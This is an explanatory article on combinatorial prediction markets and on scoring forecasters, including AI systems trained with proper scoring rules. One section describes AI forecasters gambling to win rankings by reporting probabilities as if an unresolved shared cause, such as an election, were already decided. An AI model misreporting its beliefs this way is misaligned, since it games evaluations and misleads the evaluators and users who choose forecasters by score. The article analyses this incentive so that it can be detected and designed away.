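These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out good approximations, or fast methods for events with simple links. For the horse race, Chen and colleagues propose an approximate market maker that stores one number for each combination of horse and finishing position. With ten horses, it stores 100 numbers instead of 3.6 million, one for each finishing order, and the patron's loss is still bounded.

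### Small tables for a chain

A chain is easy to price if each stage depends only on the one before it. The market maker can then store one small table for each pair of neighbouring stages. The first two rows below contain the full joint forecast for the three-stage plan. A stage that never starts counts as a failure.

| Stages in the table | Both succeed | Only the earlier succeeds | Only the later succeeds | Both fail |
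|---|---|---|---|---|
| One and two | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two and three | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One and two, after a bet | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Two and three, after a bet | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.28 |

To find the probability of a branch, the market maker multiplies one entry from each table and divides by the probability of the result at stage two, which both tables include. For overall success, this gives 0.6 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.3.

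The specialist's bet from the last section raises the chance of passing stage two, if reached, from 0.75 to 0.9. This changes the table for stages one and two, and raises the overall probability of passing stage two from 0.6 to 0.72. In the other table, the market maker multiplies the entries in which stage two succeeds by 0.72/0.6 and those in which it fails by 0.28/0.4. In a longer chain, it would then adjust each later table in turn in the same way. A chain of 30 stages needs 29 tables with four entries each, or 116 numbers instead of a billion, and the computation for each bet grows only in proportion to the chain's length.

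The same idea works for any Bayesian network. A standard method, the junction tree algorithm, groups the events into overlapping clusters, stores a table for each cluster, and passes changes from one to the next. Each yes/no event added to a cluster doubles the size of its table, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster, which the network's *treewidth* measures.

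Shared causes add little computation if the market lists them as events. If all 30 stages in the chain also depend on one funder's solvency, each cluster contains the funder and two neighbouring stages, and 232 numbers are enough. But if the market omits the funder, any stage's result is evidence about the funder and therefore about every other stage. An exact forecast may then need a single cluster of all 30 stages, which has about a billion combinations of outcomes.

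Real questions can also have a manageable structure. Laskey and colleagues describe 18 linked questions on topics such as Arctic ice, sardine catches and invasive insects. Listing the probability of every combination of answers would take over 200 billion numbers, but their Bayesian network needs about 1,500.

*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) tested the method on random networks of 30 to 960 yes/no variables. The method handled a treewidth of 10 easily but slowed noticeably at 20, while adding variables at a fixed treewidth made little difference. Speed therefore depends more on how densely the events are linked than on how many there are. Hanson conceded on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people's best answers to real questions don't fit in a network of low treewidth. A market that uses such a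 network therefore simplifies how events are related.

### Which bets keep the tables small

A bet can create a link between outcomes that the market maker's existing tables cannot represent. Suppose three parts of a machine each work with probability 0.5, independently, and the market maker has one table for parts one and two and another for parts two and three. Someone then buys a contract that pays if parts one and three both work. The new prices link those two parts even when the result for part two is known, so the market maker needs a table covering all three.

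Pennock and Xia (2011), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, work out which bets never cause this problem. In a suitable network, a bet is safe if every pair of events in it is directly linked. In a chain, any bet on a single stage or on two neighbouring stages is therefore safe. So is a bet on the success of the whole three-stage plan, because it is the same as a bet on passing stage three.

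Even a bet on one event can make two independent causes of that event dependent, and a network with no link between those causes can't represent the new prices. Suppose a project goes ahead only if it gets both a grant and a permit, each with an independent probability of 0.5. If a trader raises the project's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the prices of the grant and the permit both rise to 0.67. The chance of getting both is now 0.5, more than the 0.44 that independence would give. Pennock and Xia prove that bets on single events are guaranteed to avoid this problem only in networks where any two direct causes of an event are linked. The market maker therefore has to include a link between the grant and the permit from the start, even if everyone thinks they are independent.

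If a trader wants to make an unsafe bet, the market maker can refuse it, enlarge the tables, or approximate. For the approximation, Sun and colleagues suggest keeping the old structure and using the joint forecast closest to the exact one in relative entropy. The forecasting market SciCast let users add links, but required a minimum investment to offset the extra computation.

The market maker also has to know the most each trader could lose. Suppose B has a 0.5 chance, *b* is 100, and a trader makes two bets, one raising B's chance to 0.8 if A happens and the other lowering it to 0.2 if A doesn't. Each bet could lose about 92, but only one will count, because A either happens or doesn't. So 92 is enough to set aside, though a simple accounting system would add the two losses and set aside 183. Sun and colleagues show that a second set of tables with the same structure can track a trader's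 gains and losses and find the worst case. In *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Laskey and colleagues, 2014), the tables cover only the questions that trader has bet on, which usually saves time.

Speed may matter more if the traders are AI agents. Sun and colleagues simulated a market on a 37-variable network. The market locked for 0.3 seconds after each bet and rejected any bets that arrived during the lock. It rejected 4% of bets when eight arrived a minute and 14% when 30 did. Better hardware and a queue would help, but a few hundred agents can easily place more than 30 bets a minute.

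### Selling fewer contracts

Another approach is to guarantee consistent prices only for the contracts on sale, instead of pricing every combination. Laskey and colleagues describe a general framework for this by Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, who prove that a market maker meeting a few reasonable requirements must use a convex cost function. Prices are again the slopes of this function, and the LMSR is a special case.

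The three-stage plan shows what the framework has to achieve. Suppose the market sells one contract on passing each stage. The possible payouts are (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and a set of prices is coherent if it is a weighted average of these. This is equivalent to

$$1\ge p_1\ge p_2\ge p_3\ge 0.$$

If the cost function's slopes always satisfy these inequalities, no trader can make a guaranteed profit. The market maker never needs to list the branches, and a plan with ten stages needs only eleven inequalities.

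This case is easy because each success implies all the earlier ones. For events with more complicated links, the number of inequalities can grow exponentially, and checking them all becomes the new bottleneck. The market also provides less information, because it has no prices for combinations that it doesn't sell.

### Removing inconsistencies after each trade

*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, by Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, describes a compromise that allows many more combinations but tolerates some inconsistency between prices. The market maker runs a separate LMSR for each group of related contracts, then looks for prices that contradict one another. Suppose A costs 0.6, B costs 0.7, and a contract on both costs 0.2. A trader could buy the contract on both, a contract against A for 0.4 and a contract against B for 0.3, spending 0.9 in total for a payout of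 at least 1 whatever happens. Making a riskless profit from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage.

The market maker makes this trade with itself, which moves the prices until the guaranteed profit is gone. There are too many constraints on consistent prices to list in advance, so it searches for ones that the current prices violate, a technique called constraint generation. This runs in the background, so traders still get quick quotes.

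Market prices can be consistent for every pair of events but inconsistent overall. Suppose the market probability is 0.5 for each of A, B and C, and 1 for any two of them turning out differently. Any one pair could behave this way, but three yes/no events can't all differ from one another. Someone who sold, for each pair, a contract paying $1 if the two events differ would collect $3 and pay out at most $2.

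Integer programming can find contradictions of this kind. The solver assigns yes or no to every event, subject to the logical rules, to find the least profitable outcome for a given set of trades. If even that outcome gives a profit, the prices are inconsistent. Solvers handle many large integer programs well, but the worst cases can take exponentially long, so the market maker could keep using the quick checks for quotes and run the integer program when there is time.

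### The 2012 US election market

Dudík and colleagues tested their market maker in a public game called WiseQ, which ran from 16 September to 6 November 2012. Each player got 1,400 points of play money and could choose from millions of predictions about the US elections, such as one party winning both Ohio and Virginia. In all, 437 people made 3,137 trades. They bought 514 different contracts, and 261 of them had only one buyer. Without a market maker, many of those buyers would probably have found nobody to trade with.

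The prices gave conditional and joint probabilities, which can't be worked out from separate forecasts of each outcome alone. On 4 October, the morning after the first presidential debate, they gave Mitt Romney a 17% chance of winning the presidency, or 41% if he won Ohio. His chance of winning all of Florida, Ohio and Virginia was 11%.

Dudík and colleagues compared WiseQ with PredictWise, which combined polls, betting markets and a statistical model. Measured by log score, WiseQ was more accurate than PredictWise for most of the period on the 51 presidential races (the states and Washington, DC), and slightly less accurate on the 33 Senate races.

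They also scored forecasts for all 1,275 pairs of presidential races. PredictWise had only forecast each race separately, so they combined its forecasts in two ways. One treated the states as independent. The other ranked the states by a candidate's chances and assumed that the candidate would win a state only if they also won every state ranked above it. WiseQ scored better than both, by a wider margin than on individual races.

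This is encouraging, but 1,275 pairs from one election provide much less evidence than 1,275 independent pairs would, because a single national swing affects them all. Both comparison methods were also crude, since one assumed no dependence between states and the other assumed the most extreme kind. Some of the accuracy also came from the organisers rather than the traders. The organisers set the opening prices, which included some correlation between states and were already very accurate for the presidential races.

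To test whether linking contracts helped, the researchers replayed the trades in a linked market, which removed inconsistencies, and in one that priced each group of contracts separately. With the best choice of *b* for each, the linked market had the better log score on all three sets of forecasts. On the quadratic score, it was clearly better only for the Senate, House and governor races, and the separate markets did slightly better on the presidential ones. The researchers had to guess the highest price each trader would have paid, and the replay couldn't show how people would have reacted to different prices.

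The best *b* was about 3,000 for presidential forecasts but only 20 for the Senate, House and governor races, which attracted far fewer trades. WiseQ used a single value for everything, lowering it from 1,000 to 350 during the game. A market on a long chain would probably face the same problem, because traders would be much more interested in overall success than in the middle stages.

### Laboratory and field trials

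*An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) used laboratory experiments to compare simple markets, two kinds of combinatorial market, and people who forecast alone under a scoring rule. One combinatorial market used a market maker, and the other collected orders and settled them together. The researchers also combined the individual forecasts into group forecasts in two ways. In one version three people forecast three yes/no variables, and in the other six people forecast eight, which have 256 combinations. The same design would suit AI forecasters, because the experimenter controls who knows what. It can't test the methods for large networks, though, because a computer can easily list 256 prices.

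The largest trials of Bayesian-network markets took place outside the laboratory. George Mason University (2011) announced a $2.2 million contract from IARPA for its team to join a programme forecasting world events. The team's market, DAGGRE, ran from September 2011 to May 2013. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, report that it had about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month. It used a network with a treewidth of about 5 and allowed only bets that fitted the network's existing structure.

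For most of that time, DAGGRE was an ordinary market. Overcoming Bias' *Combo Markets, Live!* announced after the 2012 election that users could make conditional forecasts, such as the chance of foreign armies fighting in Syria if Syria used chemical weapons. The organisers gave out $3,000 a month in gift cards, but in proportion to activity rather than accuracy. The separate Good Judgment Project won IARPA's tournament, but this is weak evidence about combinatorial markets because the two teams differed in many other ways.

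SciCast, the successor to DAGGRE, covered science and technology. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that it had over 10,000 users and about 800 questions by January 2015. Small payments for activity caused large spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The organisers then began testing prizes for accuracy.

Even with that many users, SciCast received only about 200 forecasts a day, or one per question every four days. Its 800 questions form about 320,000 pairs, so users can't have considered most of the possible links. AI forecasters could help, since they can review far more links than volunteers.

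IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports that SciCast beat accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%. That figure is the best case for the market as a whole. To find out whether conditional bets helped, the organisers would have needed to give the same questions to two similar groups and let only one group make conditional bets. The field trials therefore show that the software worked with real users, but they provide little evidence that combinatorial betting made the forecasts more accurate.

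### Related contracts on today's exchanges

The big prediction exchanges, such as Polymarket, mostly match buyers with sellers instead of computing prices from one joint forecast. A trade on one contract doesn't automatically change the prices of related contracts, so prices stay consistent only if traders notice mismatches and trade to correct them.

Suppose a contract on a drug's approval by June costs 0.40 while one on its approval by December costs 0.35. These prices are incoherent, because any approval by June is also an approval by December. A trader could buy the December contract for 0.35 and bet against approval by June for 0.60. The total cost is 0.95, and at least one of the bets always pays 1.

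Such a gap can persist even when traders are careful. Fees could use up the profit of 0.05, and the trader's money might be tied up for months. There may be too few shares on offer at those prices to make the trade worthwhile. The two contracts might also define approval differently, in which case the profit isn't guaranteed. An evaluator who uses exchange prices as a reference forecast for a chain should therefore first check that the prices are coherent.

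Some exchanges also sell contracts that pay only if several events all happen, which bookmakers call parlays. Their prices give some information about how the events depend on each other. If a contract on A costs 0.6, one on B costs 0.5, and one on both costs 0.42, the implied chance of B given A is 0.42/0.6 = 0.7. But the 0.42 may include the seller's profit margin, and even a small margin would distort the conditional forecast. If the true chance of both is 0.39, the chance of B given A is only 0.65.

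| Market | Who sets the prices | Are all prices consistent? | Is it a combinatorial market maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGGRE and SciCast | An LMSR on a Bayesian network | Yes | Yes, for bets that fit the network |
| WiseQ | Many linked LMSRs | Not always | Partly |
| Separate contracts on Polymarket | Traders | Only if traders close the gaps | No |
| Multi-event contracts on exchanges | Whoever offers to trade | Not necessarily | No |

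## Why do shared causes reward forecasters who gamble?

A market scoring rule pays traders according to their scores. Most contests and benchmarks instead rank forecasters, and whoever comes first gets the attention and often the money. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts earn the best score on average, but someone who only wants to win may accept a worse average for a better chance of an outstanding score. When many questions depend on one unresolved cause, a forecaster can get that chance by guessing how the cause will turn out.

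### A hidden coin

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows this with a simple model. Someone flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, a second coin has a 2/3 chance of heads on every flip, and if it lands tails, the chance is 1/3. Without knowing how the first coin landed, forecasters must give a probability of heads for each of 100 flips of the second coin before any of them happen.

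The honest forecast is 0.5 each time, the average of 2/3 and 1/3. A gambler assumes the hidden coin landed heads and reports 2/3 each time. The table shows the expected log scores of the honest forecaster, this gambler, and a gambler who assumes tails.

| Report for every flip | If the hidden coin is heads | If it is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −63.7 | −86.8 | −75.2 |
| 1/3 | −86.8 | −63.7 | −75.2 |
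| 1/2 (honest) | −69.3 | −69.3 | −69.3 |

A gambler beats the honest forecaster by 5.7 nats on average if the guess is right and trails by 17 if it is wrong. The honest forecaster has the best average score, but if one gambler bets each way, the honest forecaster comes first only when there are between 42 and 58 heads, which happens about 4% of the time. The Brier score gives the same winner as the log score for every possible number of heads. Adding more flips makes it more certain that whichever gambler guessed right will finish ahead.

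*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an almost identical example with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, and points out that the many flips contain only one underlying event that matters.

### Gambling in real contests

The shared cause is often an election. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI system in September 2024 that has to forecast events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. An honest system would forecast each event under a Republican and a Democratic president, then average the two forecasts, weighted by each party's chance of winning. A system built to top the ranking would pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain. It might even pick the less likely winner, if that result would make the other questions easier to predict.

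Ryan Kupyn, who won a 2022 forecasting contest, described doing something similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports that 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes/no questions. Kupyn thought others were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He gave those outcomes higher probabilities than he would have given them in isolation, because "last place was no worse than second". He also looked for outcomes that few other entrants would predict. He thought he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia hadn't invaded.

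Kupyn's belief about the invasion was sincere and right, so his win was only partly a gamble. But the entrant in eighth place also admitted being deliberately overconfident. The entry form had told people that honest forecasts were the best strategy. Honest forecasts did give them the best expected score, but not the best chance of winning.

AI developers can automate this. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

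### What joint scoring changes

The honest forecaster in the coin example knows that the flips will tend to lean the same way, but separate forecasts of 0.5 can't express this. A joint forecast can. Let $P_H(x)$ and $P_T(x)$ be the probabilities of a whole sequence of flips *x* if the hidden coin is heads or tails. The honest joint forecast is the even mixture

$$M(x)=\tfrac12P_H(x)+\tfrac12P_T(x).$$

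Neither term can be negative, so *M*(*x*) is at least half of $P_H(x)$, and taking logs gives

$$\ln M(x)\ge\ln P_H(x)-\ln2.$$

The same holds for $P_T(x)$. The honest forecaster therefore scores at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, below the lucky gambler, however many flips there are. The unlucky gambler scores about 22 nats below the honest forecaster on average. More generally, a forecaster who gives probability *w* to the true hidden state scores at most ln(1/*w*) nats below someone who bet everything on that state.

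The forecaster can give probabilities for all 2^100 sequences with three numbers: the probability that the hidden coin is heads, the chance of heads on each flip if it is, and the chance if it isn't. The evaluator can also ask for a forecast of each flip given the results so far. The forecaster's probability of heads starts at 1/2, rises to 5/9 after one head and 3/5 after two, and approaches 2/3 if heads keep outnumbering tails. If the shared cause is something people will eventually observe, like an election, the evaluator can score the forecast of it as the first stage of a chain.

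Joint scoring also limits how far anyone can get ahead of a correct forecast by luck. Suppose the true joint forecast is *M* and a rival submits *Q*. The average value of *Q*(*x*)/*M*(*x*) is at most

$$\sum_x M(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}=\sum_x Q(x)=1.$$

If a non-negative quantity averages at most 1, the chance that it reaches $e^m$ is at most $e^{-m}$. So the rival has at most a 5% chance of leading by 3 nats, and at most about a 0.3% chance of leading by 5.7. When the evaluator scored the flips separately, a gambler had nearly a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster, typically by about 5.7 nats.

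An evaluator can use this bound to judge whether a lead is large enough to be meaningful. With one rival, a lead of 3 nats is fairly good evidence that the trailing forecast wasn't the true one. If there are 100 rivals, one of them is much more likely to take a large lead by luck, so the lead has to be about 7.6 nats to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%.

### Why prizes for first place still reward the gamble

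Joint scoring makes the lucky gambler's lead small, but the gambler still wins. The honest forecast is the average of the two gamblers' forecasts, so one gambler beats it unless there are exactly 50 heads, in which case all three tie.

Suppose nine of ten entrants report the honest mixture. If the tenth does the same, all ten tie and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If the tenth entrant bets on heads instead, that entrant wins outright about half the time, even though their expected score is 10.9 nats worse.

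Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly best. Once the rival entries are set, each report a forecaster could submit wins under some outcomes and loses under the rest. There are finitely many ways to divide the outcomes like this but infinitely many possible reports, so different reports must sometimes give the same chance of winning.

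*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that honesty isn't always the best strategy in a contest with many questions, even when the questions are independent. Weak forecasters have a reason to exaggerate, while a clear leader may do better by reporting forecasts closer to everyone else's. Suppose the leader knows that each event has a 0.9 chance, and the rivals all say 0.5. Under the Brier score, a leader who honestly reports 0.9 wins if more than 70% of the events happen, while a leader who reports 0.7 wins if more than 60% happen.

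With 32 independent events, though, this hedge adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the leader's chance of winning. Shared causes are a more serious problem because the gamble succeeds about half the time, and adding questions doesn't help. Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters will be approximately honest if each is unsure enough about the outcomes and about how good the other is.

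### A hundred questions can be worth eight

Shared causes also make it harder to tell who is better when everyone is honest. In the coin example, the chance of heads is always 1/6 above or below 1/2, so any two flips have a covariance of (1/6)² = 1/36. Each flip has a variance of 1/4, and dividing gives a correlation of 1/9. When *n* outcomes all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is about as precise as the average of

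$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent outcomes. This is called the *effective sample size*. For 100 flips it is 100/12, or about 8, and it can never exceed 9 however many flips there are. Spreading the questions over more causes helps much more than adding questions about the same one.

| Hidden coins | Flips for each | Total flips | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
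| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 69 |

A leaderboard that ignores shared causes will have error bars that are too narrow. After 400 flips with one hidden coin, the lucky gambler leads the honest forecaster by about 23 nats. The usual formula gives this lead a standard error of only 6.5, so it looks highly significant. If the evaluator could repeat the test with new hidden coins, the lead would have a standard deviation of about 47 nats, and the gambler would be behind on average. The smaller standard error is correct for further flips of the same biased coin, on which the gambler would keep winning, but someone choosing a forecaster for next year needs to know how each would do with a new coin.

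When there are many questions, even weak correlations between their scores can make a bot's average much less certain. In the spring 2026 bot tournament run by Metaculus, the top bot averaged 18.9 points over the questions it answered, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.2 to 22.6. The tenth averaged 13.9, with an interval from 9.2 to 18.6, so the two intervals already overlap. If the scores on the tournament's 297 questions had an average correlation of just 0.01, intervals that treated them as independent would need to be about twice as wide.

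### Resampling by shared cause

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for language-model tests with related questions. To compare two forecasters, let $d_i$ be the difference between their scores on question *i*, and $\bar d$ the average difference over all *n* questions. The evaluator sorts the questions into clusters and calculates

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

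If one forecaster did unusually well on a whole cluster, the differences add up before the evaluator squares them, which makes the standard error larger. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models, clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a maths test that repeats the same problems in several languages.

Taking the difference between two forecasters' scores also removes some shared luck. If both bet on the same election result, the effect of the bet largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel if they bet on different results, or if only one of them bets.

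The evaluator can also resample whole clusters. For a contest with questions about 30 separate causes, the steps are:

1. Group together all the questions that depend on each cause.
2. Draw 30 groups at random, allowing the same group to come up more than once, and keep every question in each group drawn.
3. Recalculate the scores and the ranking.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and record how often each forecaster comes first and how much the score differences vary.

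Drawing individual questions instead would break up the groups, and the results would again look too certain.

Neither method works with only one cluster. The differences from the average then add up to zero, so Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, and resampling draws the same cluster every time. With just a few clusters, both methods usually understate the uncertainty. Deciding which questions belong together takes judgement, since an election might affect questions about trade, which might affect questions about inflation. It is safer to use broad clusters and to fix them before the outcomes are known.

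### Separate test periods and smaller weights

Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that a gambler has to guess right repeatedly. In the coin example, a gambler who makes a new guess for each period of 100 flips beats the honest forecaster about 48% of the time over one period, 25% over two and 6% over ten. The forecasts also have to be made on different dates. Otherwise, forecasts for early 2025 and late 2025 could both depend on the same bet about the 2024 election.

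This works less well with many entrants. If 100 gamblers each make their own guesses for ten periods, at least one will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. The Metaculus tournament had 173 bots. Retesting only the leaders on a new set of causes takes less work, and luck with the first set won't help them with the second.

Another approach is to give related questions less weight. In 2024, Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of *N* logically related ones a weight of

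$$\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}.$$

Three related questions then count as 1.5 in total, and six count as 2.4. When Metaculus applied weights to an unfinished tournament, one bot rose from 13th to 6th and another fell from 18th to 36th. The first bot rose largely because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms, which counted for less after the weighting.

This formula would count the 100 coin flips as 6.6 questions, fairly close to the effective sample size of 8. But this is partly a coincidence, because the formula doesn't depend on how strongly the questions are correlated. The flips should count as 100 questions if they were independent, and as 1 if they always landed the same way.

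Weights that the organiser sets beforehand don't affect the incentive to maximize expected score, and they stop one cause from dominating a varied tournament. But they don't remove the reward for gambling. If every question depends on the same hidden coin, for example, lowering all the weights equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Metaculus also used the weights in its significance tests, including one that resampled individual questions. That test accounts for the reduced amount of information, but it doesn't keep related questions together. Its confidence intervals were generally narrower than those of a weighted t-test, although the organisers had expected them to be more conservative.

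### Paying by score or by lottery

The simplest way to remove the incentive to gamble is to pay everyone in proportion to their score. The gambler in the coin example then loses, on average, the money equivalent of 5.9 nats if the evaluator scores the flips separately and 10.9 nats if the evaluator scores them jointly.

The payment must fall for bad scores as well as rise for good ones. Suppose an organiser pays £1 for each nat by which a forecaster beats a constant forecast of 0.5, and nothing to those who do worse. The honest forecaster in the coin example earns nothing when the flips are scored separately, while the gambler earns about £2.90 on average. The organiser can solve this by giving everyone a starting sum and deducting losses from it, but only if the sum covers the worst losses.

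Organisers often prefer a single prize because it attracts more publicity and is easier to administer. Witkowski and colleagues therefore designed a lottery in which better scores buy a better chance of winning. With *n* forecasters, forecaster *i* wins with probability

$$\frac1n+\frac1n\Big(R_i-\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is the forecaster's average score under a strictly proper rule with values between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier loss. Forecasters can't change their rivals' scores, so they maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their own expected score. Honesty is strictly best even if the events are correlated in complicated ways.

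In the contest with nine honest entrants, the tenth has a 10% chance of winning this lottery if they report 0.5 for each flip, and about a 9.7% chance if they bet on heads. If the highest score won instead, betting on heads would raise their chance from 10% to about 48%.

The lottery rarely picks the best forecaster, because nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, which is 1.2% in a contest with 173 bots. It also needs a bounded score, so the organiser can't use the log score.

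Witkowski and colleagues also propose a version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the probability that this picks the best forecaster approaches 1. But it rewards honesty only if forecasters think the questions are unrelated. With one hidden coin and enough flips, a gambler who guesses right wins the most lotteries, so this version also rewards gambling.

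Frongillo and colleagues study a method that chooses one forecaster, each with probability proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where *S* is the forecaster's total quadratic score and *η* controls how much the score matters. A small *η* keeps forecasters approximately honest, even if each event is strongly linked to a limited number of others. The number of events needed to guarantee a good choice grows with the square of the number of events linked together. For a 95% chance of choosing one of ten forecasters whose average excess Brier score is within 0.1 of the best, the theorem requires about 295,000 events if they are independent and 7.4 million if each belongs to a block of five. A real contest might need far fewer, but the guarantee doesn't cover the hidden coin because every flip is linked to every other.

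*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scores forecasters without using lotteries. It compares each forecaster's predictions with a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, chosen after the fact to fit the outcomes of the other questions. If an event with a 5% chance happens, this combination might still put its probability close to 5%, so a forecaster who said 6% isn't penalized for bad luck. On real forecasting data, the method predicted forecasters' later performance better than ordinary scoring did.

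However, the method assumes that questions are independent, and the flips in the hidden coin example are not. Suppose several entrants bet on heads and guess right. Their forecasts fit the other flips best, so the reference moves towards 2/3. The method then treats the lucky guess as the truth and scores the honest forecasters as if they had made a mistake.

Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no significant competition that had used either kind of randomised selection, and thought organisers' dislike of randomness was an important reason. Paying by score is easier for a benchmark of AI systems than for a public contest, but developers may still care more about being able to say their system came first.

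### Do AI forecasters gamble?

In 2025, Paleka and colleagues said it was unclear whether language models gambled in this way, partly because the models' answers weren't very consistent. Newer evidence is indirect. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast the results of 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. None of the 21 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant. The models weren't taking opposite sides on most matches, but they could all have been making the same bet.

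Developers' methods also suggest that they aren't gambling deliberately. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winners in Metaculus's fall 2025 bot tournament combined several forecasts. If half of a system's runs assume one election result and half assume the other, averaging them moves the forecast back towards the honest one. Averaging doesn't help if every run leans towards the same result.

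A ranking can also reward gambles nobody intended. If 173 bots have different political or economic assumptions, some of those assumptions will happen to fit one season's events, and the bots that have them will tend to rank highest. Training a model on outcomes from one period could favour lucky assumptions in the same way.

An evaluator could look for such bets by asking a system about the shared cause. Suppose a system gives each of two candidates a 0.5 chance of winning an election, and gives a policy a 0.9 chance of being adopted if one wins and 0.1 if the other wins. Its overall forecast for the policy should then be 0.5. If it forecasts 0.85 instead, and its other forecasts also shift towards what it expects if the same candidate wins, it is in effect betting on that candidate.

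## What do AI systems learn to report under different scores?

A scoring rule can also serve as a training reward. A developer gives a language model a question about an event that happened after the model's training data ended, and the model writes several answers, each ending in a probability. The developer scores each answer against the outcome, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above average. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of by copying examples.

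If the rule is proper, honest probabilities earn the best expected reward, but a model may never reach them with limited data and computing power. Suppose an event has probability *p* and the model reports *q*. For any smooth proper rule, the slope of the expected reward is

$$w(q)\,(p-q),$$

where *w* is never negative. Proper rules therefore all push the report towards the truth, but with different force. The Brier score has *w* = 2 everywhere. The log score has *w* = 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 4 when the report is 0.5 and about 101 when it is 0.01.

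### Five proper rules, one model

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in practice in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, each time with a different strictly proper reward, and evaluated each version on 965 other questions. Three rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two were beta scores, which let the designer choose where *w* is large. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, while Beta(8,8) emphasizes those near 0.5 so strongly that an error at 0.1 gets about 1/1,300 as much correction as an equal error at 0.5.

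| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

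The researchers calculated calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bins by size and averaging the gap between each bin's mean forecast and the share of its events that happened. The models trained with the five rewards all did better than the original model. Always forecasting 0.285, the share of test questions that resolved yes, would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Beta(8,8) helped least, which is consistent with how weakly it rewards accuracy far from 0.5, since most of these events were unlikely.

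The log reward gave the best log score and calibration, and the Brier reward gave the best Brier score, but these leads are small and come from one training run per reward. The table pools five answers to each question. When the researchers scored only one answer per question, Beta(2,8) led on all three measures. They also trained three models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward. The log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), but runs with the same reward differed by more than that. The log reward's advantage on the log score was more consistent, since each of its three runs beat all three Brier runs.

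The versions also used different amounts of computing because some learned to write much longer answers. The version trained with Beta(8,8) averaged over seven times as many tokens as the one trained with the spherical score. Some of the differences between versions may therefore come from the amount of reasoning rather than the shape of the scoring rule, although the version with the longest answers made the worst forecasts of any trained version.

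The experiment tested single events, not chains, so it can't show which reward gives the best forecasts of linked outcomes. In the repeated runs, the Brier-trained forecasts carried more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained ones had less systematic bias and less random noise. The lower bias may matter for chains, because bias compounds from stage to stage while random errors partly cancel. If ten stages each have a 0.9 chance of success and every forecast is 0.02 too high, the implied chance that all ten succeed is 0.43 instead of 0.35.

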